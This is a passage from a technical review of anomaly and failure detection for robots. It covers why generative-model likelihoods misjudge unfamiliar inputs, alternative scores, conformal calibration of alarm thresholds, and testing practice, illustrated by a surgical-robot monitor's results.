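The same thing happened when the model had trained on pictures of clothing (2.958) and the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits (1.833). Two other kinds of generative model, including a VAE, gave similar results, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. The effect did not occur in reverse. A Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave the animals and vehicles a lower likelihood. The CIFAR-10 model gave its highest likelihood to images of a single flat colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A robot's camera might produce a similar image if mud covered the lens.

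### Data that sits inside the training data

The effect appears even in one dimension. Suppose a sensor's readings in normal operation follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution perfectly. The log-density of a reading x is then −½x² − ½ log 2π, which averages −1.42 over normal readings because x² averages 1. If the sensor partly seizes and its readings barely move from the mean, with a variance of 0.01, the average log-density rises to −0.92. A faulty reading has a higher density than a normal one about 94% of the time, so an alarm that flags low likelihoods would have an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

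Nalisnick and colleagues explain the image results in a similar way. They approximate the log-density by a quadratic curve around a point x₀, and assume that both sets of data have their mean there. In one dimension, the difference between the average log-density of unfamiliar data q and that of the training data p\* is then

E_q[log p] − E_p\*[log p] ≈ ½ · (log p)″(x₀) · (σ_q² − σ_p\*²).

The second derivative is negative near a peak, so unfamiliar data with a smaller variance gets a higher likelihood. For the sensor, the second derivative is −1 and the formula gives ½ × (−1) × (0.01 − 1) = 0.495, which is exactly the gap between the two scores.

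For images, matrices replace the second derivative and the variances. In a restricted version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, the formula reduces to the difference in variance in each colour channel, multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. The house numbers had variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The approximation therefore predicts a higher likelihood for the house numbers, whatever weights the model has after training. It also predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood, and this happened with both collections. The argument is only a local approximation and doesn't strictly cover the ordinary version of Glow, although that version behaved the same way.

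This matters for outdoor robots, because bad weather often removes detail from an image. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on altered versions of the same photographs. Likelihood separated grainy images from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the AUROC was 0.33 for fog, 0.26 for out-of-focus blur and 0.19 for changes in contrast, so these images usually scored as more normal than the clean ones.

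### Typical sets

Even if the flat grey image has the highest density, a model trained on photographs never generates it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute this to the difference between density and probability. A region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density, and in many dimensions there is very little volume near any one point.

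In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the log-density at a distance r from the centre is r²/2 lower than at the centre. For a random sample, r² is the sum of 1,000 squares that each average 1, so r² is close to 1,000 and r is close to 31.6. The log-density at the centre is therefore about 500 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than at a typical sample, which makes the density about 10²¹⁷ times higher. Yet about 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre, and practically none lie near it, because the region around the centre has so little volume. Halving the distance from 31.6 raises the density by a factor of about 10¹⁶³, but a ball with half the radius has only about 10⁻³⁰¹ of the volume.

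The thin shell that contains nearly all the samples is the *typical set*. More generally, an observation belongs to it if its negative log-likelihood is close to the distribution's *entropy* H, which is the average negative log-likelihood of genuine samples:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

Scores that measure distance from the centre and flag only large distances, such as FAIL-Detect's logpZO, can therefore miss unfamiliar inputs that map close to the centre. If Z has 1,000 numbers and follows a standard normal distribution in normal operation, the usual score is around 1,000. An observation that maps exactly to the centre scores 0, which is far from the usual score but is treated as the most normal one possible. The surprise index for Gaussian measurements has the same weakness, since it returns 1 at the centre.

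Suppose a software fault replaces 1,000 independent sensor readings with their long-run averages. Each reading looks ordinary on its own, but in normal operation all 1,000 would almost never be average at once. An alarm with only an upper limit would miss this fault, but adding a lower limit would detect it.

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the idea into a test for batches of images. They estimated H from the training images, averaged the negative log-likelihood over a batch, and rejected the batch if the two differed by more than a threshold in either direction. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from familiar images held out of training. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images, all batches of ten house-number images, and about 1% of familiar batches.

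The test fails when unfamiliar inputs have ordinary likelihoods. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate them. Checking whether inputs fall too far inside or outside the shell in the noise space also did badly in the case that started the research, rejecting only 35% of batches of 25 house-number images. A likely reason is that a trained flow doesn't map familiar images to perfectly Gaussian noise.

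Relying on batches is also awkward for a robot because ten consecutive camera frames show nearly the same scene, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent images. Waiting for more varied frames would delay the alarm.

### Simple images and low entropy

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) offer another possible explanation for the image results. They argue that the likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. They measured complexity by the size of the image file after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across their datasets was below −0.9. The likelihood also rose as they made images of random noise progressively coarser, until each was a single colour.

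Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size, L(x), from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

Suppose a photograph takes 3.4 bits under the model and 5.0 under the compressor, and a house number takes 2.4 and 3.0. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives scores of −1.6 and −0.6, so the house number now counts as more unfamiliar. With Glow, this correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. The gain was smaller for CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other objects, where the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736.

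Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, suggest why simplicity would matter so much. They found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, along with image transformations that aren't specific to the training data. Each pixel in a smooth image is easy to predict from its neighbours, whatever the image shows.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, express a similar idea mathematically. If the unfamiliar data follows a distribution Q, its average log-likelihood under a model P_θ is

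E_Q[log p_θ] = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term is the useful one for an alarm because it measures how far the unfamiliar data, with distribution Q, is from the model. The entropy H(Q) depends only on how varied that data is. Under a perfect model, training data from a distribution P has an average log-likelihood of −H(P), so the unfamiliar data scores higher on average whenever H(P) − H(Q) is greater than KL(Q ‖ P).

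The seized sensor meets this condition. The entropy is 1.42 for the normal readings and −0.88 for the faulty ones (the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative), a difference of 2.30. The divergence is 1.81, so the average log-likelihood is 0.49 higher for the faulty readings, which matches the earlier calculation.

The same equation suggests why subtracting a compressed file size can help. Serrà and colleagues' correction is a form of *likelihood ratio*, which compares the model with a more general reference model, in this case the compressor. Subtracting one average log-likelihood from the other cancels H(Q) and leaves only the difference between the two divergences. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer this as a theoretical explanation and did not measure how much each term contributes in real images.

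### Errors in the model

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) instead attributes the high likelihoods to errors in the models. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles, however many samples they took. If that is right, house numbers have zero density under the true distribution, and a perfect model would reject every one.

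A very small error in a model's probabilities can make it rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than normal ones. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally probable, and 10,000 possible unfamiliar ones. A model assigns 99% of the total probability to the normal images and 1% to the unfamiliar ones, spread evenly within each group. Each normal image then has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each unfamiliar image has a probability of one in a million. The model rates every unfamiliar image as more probable than every normal one, but it still generates a normal image 99% of the time. Its average log-likelihood on normal data is −13.83, compared with −13.82 for a model without the error. A team therefore can't validate a likelihood-based alarm by checking that its model generates realistic images or has a good likelihood on held-out normal data.

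Further support comes from models trained specifically to give certain unfamiliar images a low density. Zhang and colleagues report that such models can still give familiar images a high likelihood, so better solutions exist that ordinary training doesn't find. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models, a different family of generative model, give these unfamiliar images lower likelihoods. However, its experiments suggest that these models' densities can be inaccurate away from the training data.

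Zhang and colleagues also object to defining normality by typical sets. In a long row of biased coins that each land heads 75% of the time, the single most probable result is all heads, but it lies outside the typical set, where about 75% of the coins show heads. Replacing one of those typical results with the all-heads result would make a set of the same size that is slightly more probable, so size and probability alone give no reason to prefer the typical set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when typicality tests work, it is because unusually high likelihoods reveal the model's errors.

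If familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, a more accurate model can be a worse detector. In one experiment, a trained Glow model served as the true source of normal images, and a second Glow model was trained on 40,000 samples from it, stopping after 50 passes through the data. With celebrity faces as the unfamiliar images, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the partly trained model reached 0.98, although the latter fitted normal images less well (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45). Its errors happened to lower the likelihood of faces more than that of normal images.

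The disagreement depends largely on whether the familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this for the image collections. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that if the data did not overlap and the model were perfect, the divergence would be infinite and the paradox would disappear, so poor fit may be part of the explanation. Model error seems very plausible for the house numbers. But a seized sensor produces readings that also occur in normal operation, so even a perfect model would give them the high likelihood calculated earlier. A robot's monitor probably has to handle both model error and overlapping data.

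### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise an objection that would remain even if the model had no errors. A density depends on how someone chose to record the data. If f is a reversible way of converting one variable to another, the density changes according to

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Suppose a delivery robot's speed has a density of 0.2 at 0.1 metres per second and 0.8 at 1 metre per second, so the lower speed looks more unusual. An engineer then records the squared speed, because stopping distance depends on it. The derivative of v² is 2v, so the densities become 0.2/0.2 = 1 and 0.8/2 = 0.4. Now the higher speed looks more unusual, although the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. Changing metres to centimetres doesn't affect the surprise index, but squaring the speed does, because it changes which outcomes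 count as less probable.

In one dimension, replacing every reading with its percentile gives all possible readings the same density, so neither likelihood nor typicality can tell them apart. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, a reversible transformation can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one without changing the overall distribution. This is a problem for scores based on mapping observations to Gaussian noise, because turning normal observations into perfect Gaussian noise doesn't guarantee that an abnormal one will land far from them.

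They also give the example of an image in which most pixels are nearly black and a few are white. The black pixels are about a thousand times as common but are spread over a thousand times as many shades, so both kinds have the same density. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd, while a density score would pick out a particular dark grey that is hard to see against the black.

Zhang and colleagues reply that an observation with zero density has zero density in every coordinate system, so a perfect model could still reject it. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. Robot sensors are noisy, so this answer seems more relevant here.

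Likelihood ratios avoid the problem because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. If a background model gives each of the two speeds a density of 0.5, the ratios are 0.4 and 1.6, and squaring the speeds doesn't change them. But choosing a background model amounts to guessing how abnormal data is distributed.

### Where likelihood has worked

If the likelihood depends on the choice of coordinates, one response is to use better ones. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) pass each image through a pretrained encoder and model the density of the encoder's output. They treated ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, as normal and tested on four unfamiliar collections. With a *vision transformer*, a common type of image network, the average AUROC was 0.952. It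 rose to 0.964 when the density model also used the class labels of the normal images.

The choice of encoder had a large effect. The average was 0.932 with DINOv2, the encoder in Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor, but 0.638 with an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Convolutional encoders, an older design, gave between 0.817 and 0.832. In another test, the normal images showed healthy tissue and the unfamiliar ones contained tumours. An encoder trained on tissue images gave an AUROC of 0.894, while one trained on everyday photographs gave 0.613.

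A much simpler score, the distance to the nearest training examples, did about as well with DINOv2 (0.931) and on the tumours (0.884). Much of the performance therefore comes from the encoder. Ding and colleagues also found that more accurate density models were better detectors in DINOv2's feature space, whereas with Glow, a partly trained model had detected better than the true density.

*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) is a reply of more direct use to agents with short state vectors. It tests a simple normalising flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. The flow was trained on half the normal rows, then used to separate the other half from the abnormal rows. Its average AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best of the 13 other methods. It did worse than guessing on only one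 dataset, with an AUROC of 0.465. Plain likelihood also did better overall than the typicality test.

Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average score on these same datasets, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Their formal definition of the paradox is also lenient, because it counts a failure only if most other detectors do better by a wide margin. But the count of one dataset in 47 doesn't depend on that definition, and it is good evidence that the paradox is uncommon in tabular data.

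Tables have fewer dimensions than images, and their columns are less strongly correlated. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by reducing images to fewer components. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, cutting the components from 1,024 to 30 raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 0.08 to 0.35. That is still worse than guessing, which scores 0.5, so reducing the number of dimensions only partly solves the problem.

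These results are encouraging for the agents that Acharya and colleagues described with 4 to 17 numbers. In a standard normal distribution, the log density at the centre is higher than at a typical sample by about half a nat per dimension, which is 2 nats for a state of four numbers and 500 for a state of a thousand. The results are less encouraging for a monitor that scores a whole trajectory, because a hundred steps of a 17-number state make 1,700 numbers, and neighbouring steps are strongly correlated, much like neighbouring pixels. A stuck sensor can still score well in either case, since that problem exists even in one dimension.

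### Testing the noise itself

Bomatter and colleagues keep the original images but replace the likelihood with a different test. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a flow to turn an image into 3,072 noise numbers. For a familiar image, these should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so a single image provides a large sample to test. One statistic checks whether the numbers follow that distribution. Another checks for repeating patterns by dividing the standard deviation of the noise's power spectrum by the spectrum's mean, which should give about 1 for independent noise. SITN converts each statistic to a percentile among familiar images and takes the higher percentile.

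Checking how the individual values are distributed would catch the fault that replaces every reading with its average, because 1,000 zeros have the right mean but don't form a bell curve. The squared distance used by logpZO reduces the same values to a single total, which doesn't show how they are distributed.

The table gives the AUROC for likelihood, typicality, the correction for complexity and SITN. The typicality scores here are for single images, not batches.

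| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

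SITN was best or nearly best in every row. The correction for complexity improved on plain likelihood when the model had trained on CIFAR-10 but made things worse in the other four rows, so a correction that helps with one pair of datasets can do harm with another. Bomatter and colleagues used a different flow and compressor from Serrà and colleagues, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

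SITN had trouble separating faces from CIFAR-10 photographs (0.671). On the altered photographs, it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for likelihood, but it scored only 0.64 for fog and 0.60 for contrast. It also tended to flag familiar images with large areas of plain background, because the flow failed to turn those areas into proper noise. A robot that often faces blank walls might have the same problem. Computing the two statistics takes little time compared with converting each image back to noise.

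### The wrong question

A broader objection is summed up in the title of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). It applies well to likelihood. A likelihood measures how densely normal data crowds around an observation in a particular set of coordinates. The operator of a delivery robot wants to know how likely it is that the observation came from something other than normal operation. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

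P(unfamiliar | x) = πq(x) / [πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)],

where p is the density in normal operation, q is the density in unfamiliar situations, and π is the share of observations that come from unfamiliar situations. Suppose π is 1%. If an observation is 10 times as dense under q as under p, the probability that it is unfamiliar is about 9%. If it is 1,000 times as dense, the probability is about 91%. A model of normal operation provides only p, so it can't distinguish these two cases, however accurate it is.

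Zhang and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no score for single observations works for every unfamiliar distribution q. Any score reduces an observation to one number, and many different observations share the same number. One can therefore construct a q that redistributes probability among the observations that share a score but keeps their total probability the same. The scores then have exactly the same distribution as in normal operation, so at every threshold the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. This holds even if the score uses the true density of normal data, so a better model wouldn't help.

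Their example uses two independent, standard normal measurements. In the unfamiliar data, every point lies on a diagonal line, but distances from the centre follow the same distribution as in the original data. A plot of a few dozen points would show the line. However, a point's likelihood depends only on its distance from the centre, so neither a likelihood score nor a typicality test on single points can detect the change.

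The theorem doesn't establish how often such cases arise on real robots, and they may be rare. It does mean that a team has to decide which kinds of novelty matter to it. The team could choose an encoder that separates ice from wet tarmac, or use recordings of fog and darkness as the background in a likelihood ratio. Either choice can make the alarm much better at detecting those hazards, but there will always be some other change that sets it off no more often than an ordinary delivery does.

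## Setting the alarm threshold

An obvious way to set an alarm threshold is to pick a level that the score rarely reaches at any given moment of normal operation. Suppose a delivery robot's monitor calculates a surprise index for each of three independent variables and sounds the alarm if any index falls below 0.05. Under a correct model, each index does this 5% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm at a single check is

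1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

If the robot makes 180 independent checks during a delivery, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸⁰, or about 99.99%. Almost every successful delivery would set off the alarm, even with a perfect model.

An odd reading often lasts for several steps, so real checks are not independent, and the true figure would be lower by an amount that is hard to calculate. Dividing the 5% among all 180 tests would keep the total at or below 5%. But each index would then have to fall below about 0.0003, and few models are accurate about events that rare.

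In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tried a threshold that treats each time step separately. They aimed for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but their monitor, FIPER, raised an alarm on 35% of successful rollouts. Some of those rollouts took place in altered conditions, which probably accounts for part of the excess.

### Calibrating on whole rollouts

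*Conformal calibration* avoids the problem by using one number per rollout:

1. Choose a target false-alarm rate, α.
2. Run the robot until it has completed N successful rollouts, and keep them out of the monitor's training data. These are the *calibration set*.
3. Find each rollout's peak, which is its highest novelty score at any moment.
4. Sort the peaks from lowest to highest.
5. Set the threshold to the peak in position k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

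A rollout triggers an alarm only if its peak is above the threshold, so the number of checks no longer matters. Huang and colleagues used 19 rollouts and a 5% target, so k is 20 × 0.95 = 19 and the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. With 39 rollouts, the threshold would be the second largest peak, and one unusual successful rollout would have less influence on it.

This works because nothing would distinguish a 20th successful delivery under the same conditions from the other 19. Each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new delivery has a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of exceeding all the others. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the generative model is, as long as the rollouts are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable.

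Reusing the monitor's training rollouts for calibration would break this condition, because their scores would tend to be unusually low. The standard method in Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, therefore uses separate sets for training and calibration. Römer and colleagues used the same rollouts for both and report that this worked well, but they acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate sets.

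Using N + 1 rather than N also changes the threshold. With 20 rollouts, the ordinary 95th percentile is the 19th-lowest peak, which a new successful rollout would exceed 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. The correct threshold is the 20th. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected percentile, so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

Since k can't be larger than N, the calibration set has a minimum size, which *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives as (1 − α)/α. That is 19 rollouts for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With fewer rollouts, the method returns an infinite threshold and the alarm never sounds.

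This minimum is a practical problem for real robots. In the hardware tests of FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate but had only 12 to 23 successful rollouts with which to set the margin above the average score. With 12, even using the largest value guarantees only that the rate is at most 1 in 13, or 7.7%. They found that changing the target between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robots, because with so few rollouts the threshold often stayed the same.

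A team can smooth the scores before finding the peaks, as long as it smooths the scores from later rollouts in the same way. Ward and colleagues average over 50 time steps, giving recent ones more weight, so that a momentary spike has less effect. But a real fault may then take longer to push the average over the threshold.

### What the guarantee covers

Calibration limits false alarms but does not guarantee that a monitor will detect failures. A monitor that gave each rollout a random score would meet the 5% false-alarm target but detect only about 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues point out that a similar guarantee for detecting failures would require failure data.

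Most alarms can be false even at a 5% false-alarm rate, because the rate is measured over successful deliveries rather than over alarms. Suppose one delivery in 200 fails and the monitor detects 90% of failures. In 10,000 deliveries, it would sound the alarm on 45 of the 50 failures and about 498 of the 9,950 successes, so only about 8% of alarms would be genuine. If each alarm sends someone out to check on the robot, a 5% target may be far too high.

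The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the team might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that with any one set, the true rate will be somewhat above or below the target. Consider the level that 10% of successful rollouts exceed. If all 19 calibration peaks happen to fall below it, the threshold will be too low and the true false-alarm rate will be above 10%. For independent rollouts, the chance of this is

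0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135.

A team that calibrates on 19 rollouts with a 5% false alarm target has about a 13.5% chance of getting a false alarm rate above 10%. With 99 rollouts, the chance falls to about 2.5%. The *Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which are easy to collect in a simulator but take a lot of work on a real robot.

A team can instead choose a threshold that meets the target with a stated confidence. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes how to calculate the number of calibration runs this takes. For example, if the threshold is the largest of 59 peaks, the chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This threshold is higher, with an average false-alarm rate of only 1 in 60, so the monitor will probably miss more failures.

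Combining monitors raises the repeated-testing problem again. If two cameras each have a threshold calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate, sounding the alarm when either score exceeds its threshold can produce a rate of up to 10%, while requiring both to exceed their thresholds keeps it within 5%. FIPER requires two scores to be too high, one for the robot's observations and another for how uncertain its planned actions are.

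### Constant thresholds and time-varying bands

A constant threshold has to be above the score at the most unusual moment of a normal rollout. Suppose a delivery robot's score averages 5 on the pavement and 30 while it crosses a busy road, which it always does six minutes into the trip. With a constant threshold of 38, a score of 20 on an empty pavement won't trigger an alarm, although it is four times the average there.

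A *time-varying band* compares each moment with the same moment in earlier rollouts. Xu and colleagues split the calibration set into two groups. The first gives the average score μₜ at each time t, and a scale sₜ that can make the band wider at times when scores normally vary more. For each rollout in the second group, the team finds the largest value of

(score at time t − μₜ) / sₜ.

Ranking these values gives a margin h, and the threshold at time t is μₜ + h·sₜ. (The formula in the FAIL-Detect paper is probably a misprint, because it subtracts the score from the average, which would measure dips instead of rises.) If the scale sₜ is always 1 and the margin h is 8, the delivery robot's threshold is 13 on the pavement and 38 at the crossing, and a score of 20 on the pavement sets off the alarm.

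The guarantee is the same as for a constant threshold, because each rollout in the second group still contributes only one number. But the rollouts used to compute the average can't also be used to compute the margin, so a 5% target requires 19 rollouts in the second group alone. Huang and colleagues computed the average curve from expert demonstrations instead, which left all 19 successful rollouts for the margin.

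Bands also rely on events happening at about the same time in every successful rollout. If the delivery robot spends two minutes waiting for a gate to open, it reaches the road at minute eight, when the band is set for quiet pavement, and the crossing triggers a false alarm. Römer and colleagues give the similar example of a robot that grasps an object on its second attempt. They recommend a constant threshold for tasks that can succeed on different timetables.

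The experiments don't consistently favour one type of threshold. Xu and colleagues replaced the constant threshold for STAC, the score based on the consistency of planned actions, with a band. Detection became faster in all eight simulated settings but more accurate in only five. In FIPER's tests, the constant threshold detected 59% of failures and flagged 13% of successes, while the band detected 72% and flagged 16%. The simple per-step threshold detected 91% and flagged 35%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the constant threshold detected more failures than the band with the wrist camera but fewer with the fixed camera. Constant thresholds are still used, for example in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), and are safer when calibration rollouts are scarce or their timing varies.

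### When later rollouts differ from the calibration set

Calibrating the threshold on the policy's own successes avoids the errors that can come from using expert demonstrations, which the team often already has. A human operator and a trained policy move differently, so their runs aren't exchangeable even on the same task. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the policy's successes scored slightly lower than the demonstrations and varied less. The interquartile range of the peak scores was 2.2% to 60.9% narrower for the policy, depending on the task and camera. A threshold based on the demonstrations would probably have been too high and missed some failures. For a policy that moves more jerkily than its demonstrator, such a threshold would be too low and cause false alarms.

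Those successes also have to come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Ward and colleagues note that moments within a rollout are related, but that taking one peak per rollout means only the rollouts need to be exchangeable. They add that changes in the environment or in operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors can all break this condition. For example, nineteen deliveries on one dry afternoon satisfy the formula but provide little evidence about deliveries in a wet week.

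Xu and colleagues saw the effect on real robots. They calibrated FAIL-Detect in familiar conditions, then changed the scene. In the folding task, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, and in the cleaning task they used a green towel. False alarms became much more common with most of the scores they tested, and in some cases nearly every successful rollout triggered one. The robot's successes in the new conditions were often slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Moving the camera in a simulator increased false alarms much less.

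Retraining the policy can have the same effect as moving to a new site. *Foresight* describes a detector trained on rollouts from one robot policy, ACT, and tested on another, π0.5. Its AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. A possible reason is that π0.5 sometimes misses an object, carries on with the next one and then goes back, which a detector trained only on ACT would classify as failure. A new threshold could reduce the false alarms but wouldn't make successful and failed rollouts easier to tell apart.

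Xu and colleagues recalibrated the threshold with successful rollouts from each new setting, which generally helped. This requires collecting new rollouts each time, and a threshold that accepts slow, jerky successes may also accept some failures.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare for changes in advance by adding clutter and irrelevant objects to the scene, rewording the robot's instructions, running the policy again and including the results in the calibration set. They claim only that this makes the calibration set more like what the robot will meet, not that it makes the rollouts exchangeable. The larger calibration set improved the area under the detection curve in all four set-ups without any change to the detector's training. For one policy on a real robot, the area rose from 0.55 to 0.66. They calculated the area from just nine thresholds,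 so part of the gain may reflect how much of the curve those thresholds covered.

Another approach keeps a formal guarantee by adjusting the threshold for the change in scores. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers robots whose control policies change whenever they update their safety margins, which can shift the scores and invalidate the original threshold. If an update can raise a rollout's peak score by at most 2, for example, adding 2 to the threshold restores the guarantee. This works when engineers can calculate such a limit, which is hard for a new building or a change in the weather.

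For long deployments, Ward and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold as conditions change. If every alarm stops the robot, the only completed rollouts available for recalibration are those whose peaks stayed below the threshold. Recalibrating on these alone can never raise a constant threshold and will usually lower it, so false alarms become more frequent with each update. To prevent this, the deployment team has to let some rollouts continue under supervision after an alarm and include the successful ones in the recalibration data.

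## Testing the detector on robots

Calibrating a threshold requires only successful runs, but testing the monitor also requires failed ones. The quickest way to get failures is to cause them, for example by forcing a gripper open, moving an object halfway through the task or covering the camera, but these staged failures tend to be abrupt. Natural failures, in which the policy goes wrong without interference, take longer to collect but are closer to the failures that occur in use.

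The test also needs successful runs that were not used in training or calibration. For example, if the threshold is the highest peak in the calibration set, none of the calibration runs can trigger an alarm. Some of the test successes should come from unfamiliar conditions. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested a detector that compares the policy's internal representation of each scene with those from earlier successes. Two simulated robots had to close a box. With familiar boxes, the detector raised no alarm on 98% of the successful runs. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, it flagged every failure but also every success. A test with failures from unfamiliar conditions and successes only from familiar ones would have missed these false alarms.

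The team should fix the threshold before looking at the test failures, and report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together. It should measure delay from the moment the failure begins, which someone has to mark in each recording. An alarm before that moment may be a false alarm on a run that later happened to fail. The team should also train the monitor several times with different *seeds*, which set the random starting weights, because a single training run can do well by chance.

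### Why AUROC is not enough

Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, which here measures how well the scores rank failed runs above successful ones. AUROC is convenient for comparing scores because it needs no threshold, but a deployed monitor has to use a particular threshold.

*Foresight* tested several detectors on ManiSkill-Long, a set of four simulated tasks such as stacking six cubes. FAIL-Detect had an AUROC of 0.71, so its scores contained some information about failure. *Foresight* then calibrated an alarm and measured its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures it detects and the share of successes it doesn't flag. Even with the best of 15 false-alarm targets, balanced accuracy was 0.50, the same as for an alarm that never sounds.

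AUROC can also make a detector look worse than it is. When the team trained its own detector on runs from one policy and tested it on another, OpenVLA, the AUROC was 0.64 but the balanced accuracy was 0.90. An AUROC that low would be impossible if both figures used the same score and a constant threshold. If an alarm goes off in a share d of failed runs and stays off in a share s of successful ones, the AUROC is at least d × s. A balanced accuracy of 0.90 means that d and s average 0.90, so their product is at least 0.80. The gap probably arose because the AUROC used only each run's peak score, while the alarm used a time-varying band and could respond to a score that was high for that point in the task.

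### The surgical robot

The test by Huang and colleagues meets most of these requirements. They ran their monitor, FoMo-FD, on two simulated robot tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post. They also ran it on a physical da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research, during two tasks, pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt. After setting the thresholds, they tested the monitor on 80 new successful runs and 320 failed ones, covering 20 kinds of failure.

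Ninety of the failures were natural and 230 were induced. To induce failures, the team forced the gripper open, held the tissue in place, made the needle slip, added drops of blood to the images and repeated old camera frames, among other things. Three people marked the start of each failure, except for the induced failures in simulation, which kept their original labels. An alarm counted as a detection only if the score was above the threshold at or after the marked time.

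With the wrist camera, the monitor caught 306 of the 320 failures (95.6%) and raised a false alarm on 2 of the 80 successes (2.5%). For the failures it caught, the average delay was 0.98 seconds, ranging from 0.07 seconds for blood on the image to 3.4 seconds for an unfamiliar starting position.

The monitor caught 98.7% of the induced failures but only 87.8% of the natural ones. Most of this gap comes from misalignments, in which the robot brought the ring or the shunt to the wrong place. The monitor caught 21 of the 30 natural misalignments and 58 of the 60 other natural failures. It caught 82.0% of all spatial errors, which also include 20 induced runs with an unfamiliar starting position. A misaligned ring may be hard to detect because it moves as the robot commanded, so each short stretch of movement looks normal even though the ring ends up beside the post.

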